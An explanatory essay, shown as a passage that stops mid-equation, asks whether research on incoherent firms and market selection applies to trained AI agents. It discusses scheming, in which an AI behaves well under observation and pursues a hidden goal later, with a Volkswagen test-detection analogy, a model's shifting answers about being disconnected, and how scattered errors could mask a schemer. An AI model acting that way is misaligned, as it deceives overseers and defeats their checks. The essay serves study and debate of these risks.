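# Do lessons from incoherent firms apply to trained AI agents?

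## What is the argument from firms to AI agents?

Large companies do very difficult things, and some outlast their competitors for decades. Yet the researchers who have looked most closely at how companies make decisions have often failed to find one goal that explains what a company does. In the argument from firms, some writers on AI infer that a highly capable AI system could also be a bundle of habits with no single aim behind them. If they are right, there is somewhat less reason to worry that an advanced AI system will hide a goal of its own and behave well until it can safely act on it. Whether they are right depends on how much companies and AI systems have in common.

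A consumer-electronics maker known as Leitax is an example of what the writers have in mind. INSEAD's article *Making the Crowd Wiser* summarizes a case study of the company by two operations researchers, Rogelio Oliva and Noel Watson. Leitax's sales, operations and finance departments each made their own sales forecast, and the three forecasts differed. Staff sent spreadsheets to other departments without explaining the variables in them, and shared the rest of their information in hallways and break rooms. Departments disagree for similar reasons at most manufacturers. Salespeople want plenty of stock so that they can supply every customer, production managers want long, steady runs of a few products, and finance staff don't want money tied up in inventory.

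INSEAD gives no profit figure for Leitax, but the company was selling on a large scale while its departments disagreed. It held $55 million of inventory and turned it over 12 times a year, which works out at roughly $660 million of goods a year, valued at cost. Oliva and Watson then proposed a procedure in which an independent team gathered everyone's information into one folder, asked each department for a new forecast based on it, and averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to departments that had been right before. Accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent and inventory fell to $23 million, so about $32 million of stock had been unnecessary. The company had survived the disagreement, and its three departments kept their separate agendas under the new procedure. Oliva and Watson (2011), in *Cross-functional alignment in supply chain planning*, describe a planning process that worked in much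 this way, with departments carrying out a common plan although their formal incentives did not support it. They add that very few organizations manage this across all their departments.

### Cyert and March's firm

The classic theory of such companies is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March. They wanted to know how managers actually set prices, divide budgets and choose investments. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things from it, whereas economists of the time usually treated a firm as a single decision-maker trying to maximize profit. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes their statement that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not."

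Side payments hold the coalition together. Some are money, but many are promises about policy, which change what the firm will try to do. Gibbons, an economist who studied under March, gives the example of a business-school dean who sets the school's direction through a bargain, winning over most of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting.

The goals of a firm's members never fully agree. Firms live with this through what Cyert and March called the quasi-resolution of conflict. They divide the labor, so that each department makes sensible decisions about its own piece of the problem. They also use sequential attention, which means dealing with goals one after another. Managers hold a target for each goal, called an aspiration level, work on whichever goal has fallen below its target, and move to the next once the first recovers. This way, nobody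 has to decide how much profit a given amount of safety is worth. Researchers who tested sequential attention found that managers react to trouble with a low-priority goal only when a higher-priority one is doing well, according to the review *Content and process* (2023).

The same review also describes a study of airlines, which have to trade safety against profit, at least in the short run, because replacing aircraft models with poor safety records costs money. Two management researchers, Gaba and Greve, found that low profits made airlines respond more strongly to safety problems, apparently because an accident could finish off a company that was already weak. This complicates the idea of sequential attention, which might lead one to expect an unprofitable airline to put off safety. A threat to survival can therefore bring a firm's scattered goals into line, at least for a while.

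Managers also satisfice, which means they take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The term comes from Herbert Simon, a colleague of Cyert and March. Much of a firm's know-how lies in rules of thumb and standard operating procedures. *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) describes these as stored solutions: staff reuse what worked before when a similar problem turns up, and look for something new when results disappoint.

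The last piece is organizational slack, the resources a firm holds or pays out beyond what it needs to keep going. With enough slack, a firm can fund two departments even if their plans are incompatible. Slack builds up in good years and cushions the firm in bad ones, and Cyert and March did not think managers create it deliberately. One could read Leitax's extra inventory as slack that let three departments go on disagreeing.

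Gibbons separates this tradition's two explanations of incoherence. Simon focused on bounded rationality, the fact that nobody can think through the whole of a complicated problem, while March focused on conflict of interest, the fact that people want different things. Simon's explanation carries over to AI more easily, because any AI system has limits on how much it can work out. It is much less obvious that a single system contains parties with interests of their own.

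### Trained agents and scheming

A trained agent is an AI system, usually a single neural network, that learned its behavior in training and takes many steps to complete a task. It might read some files, run a program, look at the result and try again. A neural network is a calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, billions of them in large networks.

Nobody sets these weights by hand. Engineers start with random ones, feed the network examples and measure how wrong its outputs are. Calculus then tells them, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

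new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it an enormous number of times. A language model trains first on ordinary text, and the error measures how badly the model predicts what comes next.

Agents usually get a further stage, reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training method makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a simple version, each action in an attempt changes the weights by

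step size × (reward − average reward) × the direction that makes that action more likely

An attempt that beats the average therefore strengthens every action the system took, useful or useless. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions contributed to the reward. Repeated attempts solve much of this problem, because a useless action appears in bad attempts about as often as in good ones.

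Neither formula includes what the system is trying to achieve. Training rewards behavior, and different inner workings can produce the same behavior. An agent that has learned to repair software may have a patchwork of heuristics, habits that each respond to certain situations, such as reading the error message when a test fails or searching for a file when it is missing. Or it may have something closer to a unified objective, one goal or one consistent ranking of outcomes that explains what it does everywhere, such as getting the tests to pass by whatever means. An observer might not be able to tell which of these the agent has from routine repairs, but the difference would show on an unfamiliar task that the heuristics don't cover.

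Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an extreme patchwork, a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes (if the body is in the hallway, move north). It never looks for a new way to tidy, and nothing in it pushes it to become more consistent, because none of its reflexes leads to thoughts about improving itself. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, guessed that the training methods of the time produced something closer to this machine than to a single-minded maximizer. The guess predates today's agents, and Grace said then that existing systems were not the ones to worry about.

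The worry is scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training or under observation so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. Grace mentions a system that pretends to have the goals its trainers want so that they will set it free. This pretense makes sense only if the system cares about something that happens after training and keeps the same goal from when it behaves well until it stops. A set of if-then habits includes no such goal, which is why people who disagree about scheming often turn out to disagree about whether training produces lasting goals.

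Incoherence does not rule out scheming, though. Scheming requires one lasting goal that governs behavior when it matters, but the parts do not all have to agree. Volkswagen was presumably no more unified than other big manufacturers, yet for years it sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. A patchwork of habits can also do damage without scheming, because one of the habits is bad.

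### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from firms has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Successful firms lack a unified objective.
2. These firms are capable, and they survive competition.
3. Whatever lets them be capable and survive without a unified objective also holds for trained agents.
4. So capable, competitive AI systems need not have a unified objective.

The conclusion is only that capable AI systems need not have a unified objective. Most of them may still have one, so an argument that scheming is unlikely also needs a claim about what training tends to produce.

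Cyert and March support premise 1, though there are exceptions. A small company with one owner may come close to having a single goal, and the airlines show that even a large company can unite when it is in danger. Economists also disagree about how far competition eliminates firms that don't pursue profit. Still, most people who have worked in a large organization will find the first two premises plausible. Most of the dispute is over premise 3. A critic can accept everything Cyert and March wrote and reply that they described groups of people with their own wishes and careers, whereas training changes a whole network at once. A defender can reply that anything acting in a complicated world has limited attention and must settle for good-enough solutions.

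People were carrying ideas between organization research and artificial intelligence long before anyone worried about scheming. Simon worked on both. Augier lists Edward Feigenbaum among the students on Cyert and March's project, and Feigenbaum went on to pioneer expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge largely as if-then rules. More recently, AI-safety researchers have discussed firms in online debates about whether any system able to reshape the world must act like a maximizer of one quantity. Skeptics have pointed to companies and countries, which are powerful but look nothing like such maximizers. Their opponents answer that people who chase resources single-mindedly do tend to gain power. The skeptics grant that caring about resources helps, but see no sign that people who care about nothing else end up far ahead of people who care a fair amount and have other interests.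 Both sides are relying on impressions. One survey has at least asked people to rate how coherent organizations, animals and AI models seem to them.

### Grace's corporation argument

Grace also uses corporations, but to question the basic case for AI catastrophe. That case makes three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and their greater abilities will probably let them take control of the future. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that most of the argument still sounds plausible. Goal-directed behavior is valuable in a company. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goals, and one that pursued only revenue could do a lot of harm once it had enough influence. Companies can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The argument therefore implies that corporations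 will probably ruin the future. Grace agrees that corporations pose real problems, but people do not generally think they will end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument is missing something.

Grace notes that defenders of the basic case could reply that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough. Grace answers that defenders must add any such difference to the original argument as an explicit premise, so that the argument covers AI systems but not corporations.

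The two arguments use corporations in nearly opposite ways. Grace treats them as goal-directed and offers them as evidence against the idea that powerful, goal-directed things end in disaster. In the argument from firms, corporations have no unified objective, which is evidence against the idea that capable things must have one. One reply that Grace lists is that corporations are harmless because they are not coherent enough. Anyone who gives this reply accepts premise 1 and needs a reason to expect more coherence from AI.

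Either argument can fail without the other. For instance, governments are more powerful than any company, and some have nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, so the record of large human organizations is less reassuring when it includes governments. This is a fair objection to Grace, but it is irrelevant to whether firms have a single goal.

### Which differences count

Firms and trained agents differ in countless ways, and most of the differences are beside the point. An AI system runs on chips and a company rents offices, and nothing about goals follows from either fact. A difference bears on premise 3 only if it changes at least one of these:

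- the pressure toward a unified goal
- the cost of lacking one
- the ability to acquire one
- the time available

Commercial pressure can make AI agents either more or less coherent. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If buyers of AI share this preference, demand will push developers away from single-minded systems. How much incoherence hurts a firm also depends partly on its rivals. Leitax could afford $32 million of surplus stock as long as its competitors were not doing much better, but the same waste might have put it out of business if a competitor had none.

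A system may gain from having one goal but not know how to acquire one. Grace illustrates this with a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences run in a circle. It notices that it sometimes rates oranges above pears and sometimes below, and decides to rate them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but does not claim to know.

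Any pressure toward coherence has finite strength, and Grace points out that how fast it changes a given system is an empirical question. Weak pressure over ten thousand rounds of selection may change a system more than strong pressure over three rounds.

One difference can also affect two of these in opposite ways. If a single network has no conflicting members, it may acquire a unified goal more easily than a company would, but lacking one may also do it less harm.

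## In what sense is a firm or an AI model incoherent?

People who argue about coherence mean at least three things by the word. Some mean that a system's preferences are consistent, and others mean that its parts work toward one purpose. A recent set of experiments measures a third property, whether a system makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task. A company or an AI model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so people on opposite sides of the argument sometimes don't disagree.

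### Consistent preferences

Imagine an AI agent that books flights using two habits. If two fares differ by less than $20 it takes the faster flight, and otherwise it takes the cheaper one. Both habits are sensible. Now give it three flights to choose from:

- Flight A costs $300 and takes nine hours.
- Flight B costs $315 and takes eight hours.
- Flight C costs $330 and takes seven hours.

The agent prefers B to A, because the fares are close and B is faster, and it prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because $30 is too much extra to pay. Its preferences run in a circle, and an airline that charges $2 for every change of booking can make money from this:

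1. The agent holds a ticket for A. It pays $15 and the fee to move to B.
2. It pays another $15 and the fee to move to C.
3. It moves back to A, gets $30 back, and pays the fee again.

The agent now has the ticket it started with and $6 less, and the airline can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

A firm can end up in the same position even if everyone in it is consistent. Suppose a manufacturer's departments vote on three plans: large stocks, steady production runs, or low inventory. Sales ranks them in that order. Production prefers steady runs, then low inventory, then large stocks. Finance prefers low inventory, then large stocks, then steady runs. By two votes to one, the departments prefer large stocks to steady runs, steady runs to low inventory, and low inventory to large stocks. If the company put every change of plan to a vote, it could pay for one changeover after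 another and end up with the plan it started with.

Money pumps matter for AI because of what some writers infer from them. An agent maximizes expected utility if there is a fixed set of scores, one for each possible outcome, such that the agent always picks the option with the highest

expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × score of that outcome)

Maximizing expected utility is a precise version of having a unified objective. The coherence argument starts from the claim that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer is liable to make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. The second claim is that a highly capable AI would avoid such losses. The conclusion is that it will act like an expected utility maximizer. Writers on AI risk have often said that theorems establish the first claim.

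The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that there are no such theorems. The most famous candidate comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's choices fit a set of scores if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Their theorem does not involve exploitation. One of the four conditions is completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.

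Firms are a good place to look for incomplete preferences. The managers Cyert and March describe deal with their goals one at a time so that nobody has to decide how much profit a given amount of safety is worth. Suppose an airline's managers have no preference between a safer fleet and $10 million of extra profit. If they were exactly indifferent, one more dollar of profit would make them choose the profit. It probably wouldn't, and another million might not either, so their preferences are incomplete.

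Someone might try to exploit this gap. The managers give up the $10 million for the safer fleet, since they have no preference against it. Then someone offers them $9 million for the fleet, and they have no preference against that either. If they accept, they end up with $9 million when they could have had $10 million. Thornley points out that they could avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. This rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits such gaps. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which trades are coming and its other preferences aren't circular. But the agent has to remember what it turned down, which may be harder for a company whose managers keep changing jobs than for a program that keeps a log.

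Critics of Thornley reply that this sets the bar for a theorem too high, since it is easy to prove that an agent nobody can pump has no circular preferences. This is true, but having no circular preferences is a much weaker property than maximizing a single score. The researcher Rohin Shah had rejected the step from coherence arguments to goal-directed AI. Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, holding that the arguments do imply some push in that direction. The push may be weak, because the flight-booking agent loses its $6 only if somebody notices the circle and offers the right trades.

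### Parts that work toward one purpose

Leitax had a different problem. Each of its departments may have had consistent preferences, but the company still held $32 million of unnecessary stock because the departments' plans did not fit together.

Something similar happens to coding agents on long jobs. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* gives the example of a user who describes a feature, adds requirements along the way, and finds that the agent is now building something that doesn't solve the original problem. The likely cause, in that account, is that the early instructions lose their influence as more text piles up. Repeating the original instructions just before the decision that went wrong would test this. If the agent then gets it right, it had not acquired a different aim.

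How incoherent a system looks in this sense depends on the comparison. A commenter in an online debate about coherence says Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The commenter suggests distinguishing relative coherence, which is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve, from absolute coherence, which is the ability to put many things together at all.

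Suppose a company of ten people gets 90 percent of the work it could from them, and a company of 100,000 gets 40 percent. The big company is less than half as coherent in relative terms, yet it has the coordinated work of 40,000 people against the small company's nine. The same thing can happen in one mind. The commenter gives the example of a student who learns a textbook's theorems superficially and can then solve more problems, but whose new knowledge is badly connected to the rest. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* makes a similar distinction, using "counting-down" for coherence that consists in avoiding visible waste.

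### The 2023 survey

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested it by surveying people he knew. Four volunteers each listed one kind of entity, either AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as corporations and governments, for a total of 60. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. All of them had a PhD or were working on one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning.

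The rankings fit the theory. The smarter the first group considered an organization, the less coherent the second group considered it, and the same was true of living creatures and AI models. At a given level of intelligence, the raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures.

The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which Sohl-Dickstein took as a sign that they may have understood the question differently. It asked them to consider whether a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior, whether the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and whether the entity undermines itself. A conglomerate that builds jet engines and also lends money does badly on the first criterion but may do well on the last. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

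The list of organizations may also be skewed because people think of notable ones, and an organization can become notable by being either clever or coherent. Suppose cleverness and coherence are unrelated, so that a quarter of organizations are clever and coherent, a quarter are clever and incoherent, a quarter are dull and coherent, and a quarter are dull and incoherent. The last quarter don't become notable, so they are left off the list. Among the rest, every dull organization is coherent but only half of the clever ones are, so cleverness seems to go with incoherence. This objection is weaker for animals, which don't have to be successful to get on a list. But raters may have called an animal coherent because its behavior is easy to describe. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a similar possibility, that people understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's and may judge the crow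 incoherent when it is following a plan they don't understand.

In a parody of Sohl-Dickstein's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed the conclusion that incoherent AI is less dangerous. Amoebas in the parody observe that smarter creatures are less coherent and infer that humans are unlikely to do them much harm. But humans, though incoherent by amoeba standards, constantly kill amoebas by cleaning their kitchens. A powerful enough agent can destroy its victims without trying, even if it is much less coherent than they are. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this, suggesting that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If ability doubles while that fraction falls from 80 to 60 percent, the agent is still 50 percent more effective.

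Gwern's amoeba parody is a good answer to the claim that incoherence makes a powerful AI safe. It is a weaker answer on scheming, because people have no need to deceive amoebas. It doesn't address Sohl-Dickstein's further argument that a coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people, whereas an incoherent one would be visibly unreliable throughout its development.

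### Errors that repeat across attempts

One forecasting department might overestimate demand by 20 percent every quarter, while another is unpredictably 20 percent too high or 20 percent too low. A factory manager can learn to correct for the first department's errors but not the second's. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the scattered part variance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this distinction to AI models. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the team, which did the work through a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error in two:

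error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose an agent writes code for the same problem ten times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from 0.8, which is 0.16. The total error is the sum of the two, 0.2, and four fifths of it is variance.

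| Passes in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

For a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that rarely fails gets a high score. The measure is more informative across many tests. Of two agents that each pass 80 percent of tests overall, one that always fails the same fifth of the tests has an error incoherence of 0, while one that fails every test a fifth of the time has 0.8.

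The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose weights anyone can download. These were leading reasoning models in summer 2025, but newer systems have since overtaken them. The tasks included answering graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in situations that matter for safety. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 had to choose between two answers and switched between them on almost every attempt. The team picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

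In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation, that a short argument may make only one answer to a question look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. In that case the pattern comes from the questions and would appear with any model. The correlation still helps predict what failures on long tasks will look like, but it's weaker evidence that long reasoning itself makes a model incoherent.

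When several of o4-mini's answers to each science question were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Leitax's planners also averaged their departments' forecasts, which would have reduced errors that differed between departments but not errors they all shared. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't average actions such as sending an email.

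The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and slightly more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

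### The dispute over the measure

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepts the finding about task length but objects to almost every conclusion the team drew from the experiments. The main objection is to the word "incoherent". By the team's formula, a model that makes very few mistakes is extremely incoherent if those mistakes are random, though it may be excellent at pursuing a goal. The formula also counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gives the same answer to every question. Readers who take "incoherent" in its ordinary sense will conclude that models with high incoherence scores lack goals, which the formula does not support.

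One team member conceded much of this in reply and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a better name. The team member also mentioned kinds of coherence that the experiments had not measured, such as how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single attempt go together. The latest version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, and Hägele and colleagues have rewritten their blog post to make clear that the measure covers only what errors look like, not how common they are. They still think their results are some evidence that AI failures will look like industrial accidents, such as a nuclear meltdown caused by an AI that means to run the plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

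RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about model size. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models are at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that smarter systems were clearly more incoherent in two of the three settings. But those two settings are the 2023 survey of people's opinions and the tiny networks imitating an optimizer. Results were mixed in the third, the only one that used real language models. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, is much easier to defend.

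### Which kind of coherence scheming needs

Besides a lasting goal, a scheming AI needs enough coordination between its memory, planning and actions to serve that goal when an opportunity comes. So the relevant kind of coherence is parts working toward one purpose, in the absolute sense, because the AI could waste most of its ability and still have enough left to deceive people. It also doesn't need consistent preferences about everything. An agent with circular preferences about flights could still hide an unrelated goal.

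It is harder to settle whether scattered errors count against scheming. Sohl-Dickstein argues that they do, because a schemer would reliably bring about an outcome that people don't want, and the formula would count this as bias. RobertM, answering a different commenter, wrote that a schemer would look friendly but incoherent for as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is describing what happens when the AI acts on its goal, and RobertM is describing the ordinary mistakes it makes while it is behaving well. Someone who recorded the faults in Volkswagen's diesel cars would presumably have found unrelated defects, such as a loose trim panel or a bad sensor, and might have concluded that the company's failures were random. They would have missed the emissions software, because it worked as intended on the test.

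Scattered behavior would be evidence against scheming if the AI's aims were scattered too. If a model pursued a different goal in each session, a plan that needed several sessions would fail. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected hint at something like this, but they are answers to a questionnaire. The team also notes that its method can't easily measure hidden goals, because bias is defined only where there is a known right answer.

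The conflict and slack that Cyert and March described are mostly failures of relative coherence, and an AI could have many such failures and still scheme. The argument from firms would count against scheming only if trained agents also resembled firms in failing to carry any one goal from one situation to the next.

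## How strongly do markets select for firms with a single goal?

Cyert and March studied what goes on inside companies and wrote little about how competition affects them. The economist Sidney Winter, who reviewed their book, recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that they had no explicit model of whether competition forces firms to be efficient. The argument from firms needs such a model, because its second premise is that firms without a unified objective survive competition. If competition quickly eliminates every firm that performs worse than the best, the survival of firms without a unified objective is strong evidence that a capable system can do without one. If competition is weak, these firms might survive even though a single goal would make them much better.

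Economists call the process market selection: loss-making firms shrink or close, and profitable ones last and grow.

### Alchian and Friedman

In the 1940s, economists debated whether managers choose prices and staffing to maximize profit. Many managers seemed to use rules of thumb instead, such as adding a fixed margin to their costs. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could make useful predictions either way, because a firm's survival depends on its results and not on its managers' reasoning.

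A firm survives if it actually makes a profit, even if a larger one was possible. Its managers couldn't aim for the largest possible profit, since any decision might turn out in several ways. The firm only has to do better than its competitors. Alchian compares business to a race, in which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf."

He illustrates the process with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, so after a while only the travelers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them farsighted. If someone moves the gas stations to another road, a different group of travelers will start moving, although nobody has changed course.

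An industry can change in the same way. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes its workforce. Firms that already use few workers per machine now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so within some years the average firm uses less labor. According to Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Alchian later wrote that his theory didn't depend on the comparison with biology, which he had added because readers of a draft thought it would help. The wage example supports him, since it doesn't require any firm to inherit anything from another.

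Firms can also survive for a very long time by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management until one knows how many companies started out with it.

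Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in a 1953 essay. He argued that firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if solving equations. The behavior could come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" (quoted in the 2017 review *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*). In his view, firms that happen to act like maximizers prosper and expand, while the rest lose resources. The economist Stephen Enke thought this would happen in the long run wherever firms compete actively, because the most successful firm will be one that has optimized almost completely.

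If Friedman is right, competitive industries should have few incoherent firms, or the incoherence shouldn't affect what those firms do. If only Alchian is right, incoherent firms can survive when their rivals are no better. But even Friedman's claim is only about behavior. A firm with no unified objective would still act as if it cared only about profit if its habits happened to suit its market, and it might stop doing so when the market changed.

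### Winter's objections

Winter tested Friedman's claim in his doctoral dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). He built simple models of an industry and found that the claim depended on several important assumptions that Friedman hadn't mentioned. Hodgson (1994) remarks in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique never became as well known as Friedman's essay.

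Friedman's argument depends partly on firms continuing to do what worked, since competition can't spread a behavior that successful firms don't retain. Suppose a bakery picks its prices at random, happens to choose the most profitable ones, and opens another shop. The next month it picks new prices at random for both shops. The bakery has grown, but good pricing hasn't spread, because the bakery didn't keep the prices that worked.

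Winter thought that firms do retain their routines. His book with Richard Nelson, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), treats a firm as a set of capabilities and decision rules that it uses until it searches for better ones. This is close to Cyert and March's account, and to a patchwork of heuristics. Nelson and Winter pointed out that the most profitable rule under one set of market conditions may not be the most profitable under another, so a firm may grow large using a rule that is about to become unprofitable.

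Routines are also hard to copy. Winter's *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (2004, first given as a talk in 1967) uses baking to explain why. Economists described a technology by its ingredients, but someone with eggs and flour may not know how to bake a cake. Even a written recipe leaves things out, since it is much easier to show a person how to "stir until thick" than to describe exactly how. A large company depends on thousands of such skills, and no one in it knows them all. Winter adds that when a finance specialist succeeds an engineer as president, the company's way of working changes before the new president has made a phone call. A company therefore can't easily pass on its methods, whereas an AI developer can copy a trained network exactly.

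### Two formal models

Later economists worked out mathematically which firms survive, and their answers depend on what they assume about luck, prices and the supply of capital.

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary randomly. Its manager can choose safer or riskier projects and decides how much to pay the owners and how much to keep. The firm goes bankrupt if its capital falls to zero. Maximizing profit here means maximizing the expected total of all future dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Dutta and Radner proved that a firm that does this will fail in finite time with probability 1. Other policies give a firm some chance of lasting forever.

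A simplified example shows why. Two companies, Spender and Saver, each start with $5 million. Each earns $1 million in a good year and loses $1 million in a bad one, and six years in ten are good.

- Spender pays its owners everything above $5 million, and nothing when it has less. It never holds more than $5 million, so five bad years in a row will always bankrupt it. Any given five years have about a 1 percent chance of all being bad, so this will happen sooner or later. Spender lasts about 74 years on average.
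- Saver pays its owners $100,000 every year, which is half its average earnings. Its capital tends to grow, and the more it has, the longer a run of bad years it can stand. It has a better than 60 percent chance of never going bankrupt.

A firm that maximizes dividends behaves like Spender. In the model, each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before, so above a certain level the owners gain more by taking the money out. This serves Spender's owners, who would rather have the dividends than a company that outlives them.

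Saver can still find investors. They insist on the going rate of return, and a company with a good project can pay that rate without paying the most it could. Dutta and Radner also let new companies enter in every period and similarly found that, after a long time, nearly all the survivors are companies that don't maximize profit.

The result depends on bankruptcy being final. In practice, owners often put more money into a sound company that has had bad luck, although raising it can be costly. The model also leaves out takeovers, and Dutta and Radner say that including them may or may not change the results much. Their theorem is a good reply to Friedman, but it doesn't show that markets favor patchworks. A company devoted entirely to its own survival would also keep a large reserve, and its objective is as unified as Spender's. Holding spare capital is what helps a company last in this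 model, and it is much like Cyert and March's organizational slack.

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) left out luck and got a result closer to Friedman's view. Owners in their model can invest only in their own firms and pay for next year's production from this year's revenue. Each firm follows its own decision rule, and everyone foresees prices correctly. If two owners are equally patient and one runs a profit maximizer that consistently earns a higher return, the other owner's share of the industry's capital shrinks toward zero.

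Patience matters because it affects how much owners reinvest. Suppose one firm earns 12 percent a year for an owner who values next year's dollar at 90 cents, and a less profitable firm earns 10 percent for an owner who values it at 95 cents. In this model the firm with the larger product of return and patience wins in the long run:

1.12 × 0.90 = 1.008

1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

The less profitable firm therefore drives out the more profitable one, because its owner leaves more money in the business.

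Even when only profit maximizers are left, the economy may not settle down as textbooks assume. If firms with one kind of technology do well, they expand, and the price of their output falls. Firms with another technology then become more profitable and expand until the same happens to them. If prices respond strongly enough to output, this cycle can go on forever, with some firms always producing too much and others too little. The economist Tjalling Koopmans warned in 1957 that anyone who justifies profit maximization by selection ought to model the selection itself.

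Outside investors don't ensure that markets select for profit maximizers. If they all judge firms correctly, they never fund bad ones, so competition has nothing to eliminate. If some judge badly, they can keep bad firms going, and in some of Blume and Easley's examples these investors grow richer. Blume and Easley's later survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), concludes that the claim that markets select for profit maximizers "needs to be qualified."

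Both models are less relevant to coherence than they may seem, because every firm in them carries out its policy without internal disagreement, such as a conflict between sales and finance. The models compare firms that maximize profit with firms that do something else, so they test only whether the right goal helps a firm survive.

### The Price equation

Firms in these models also keep their policies indefinitely. Real companies change managers, and new companies replace old ones, so the effect of competition over time depends on how closely new companies resemble the successful ones. Biologists have the same problem with offspring and parents, and they use the Price equation to keep track of it. In words:

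change in the average trait = selection + imperfect inheritance

In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

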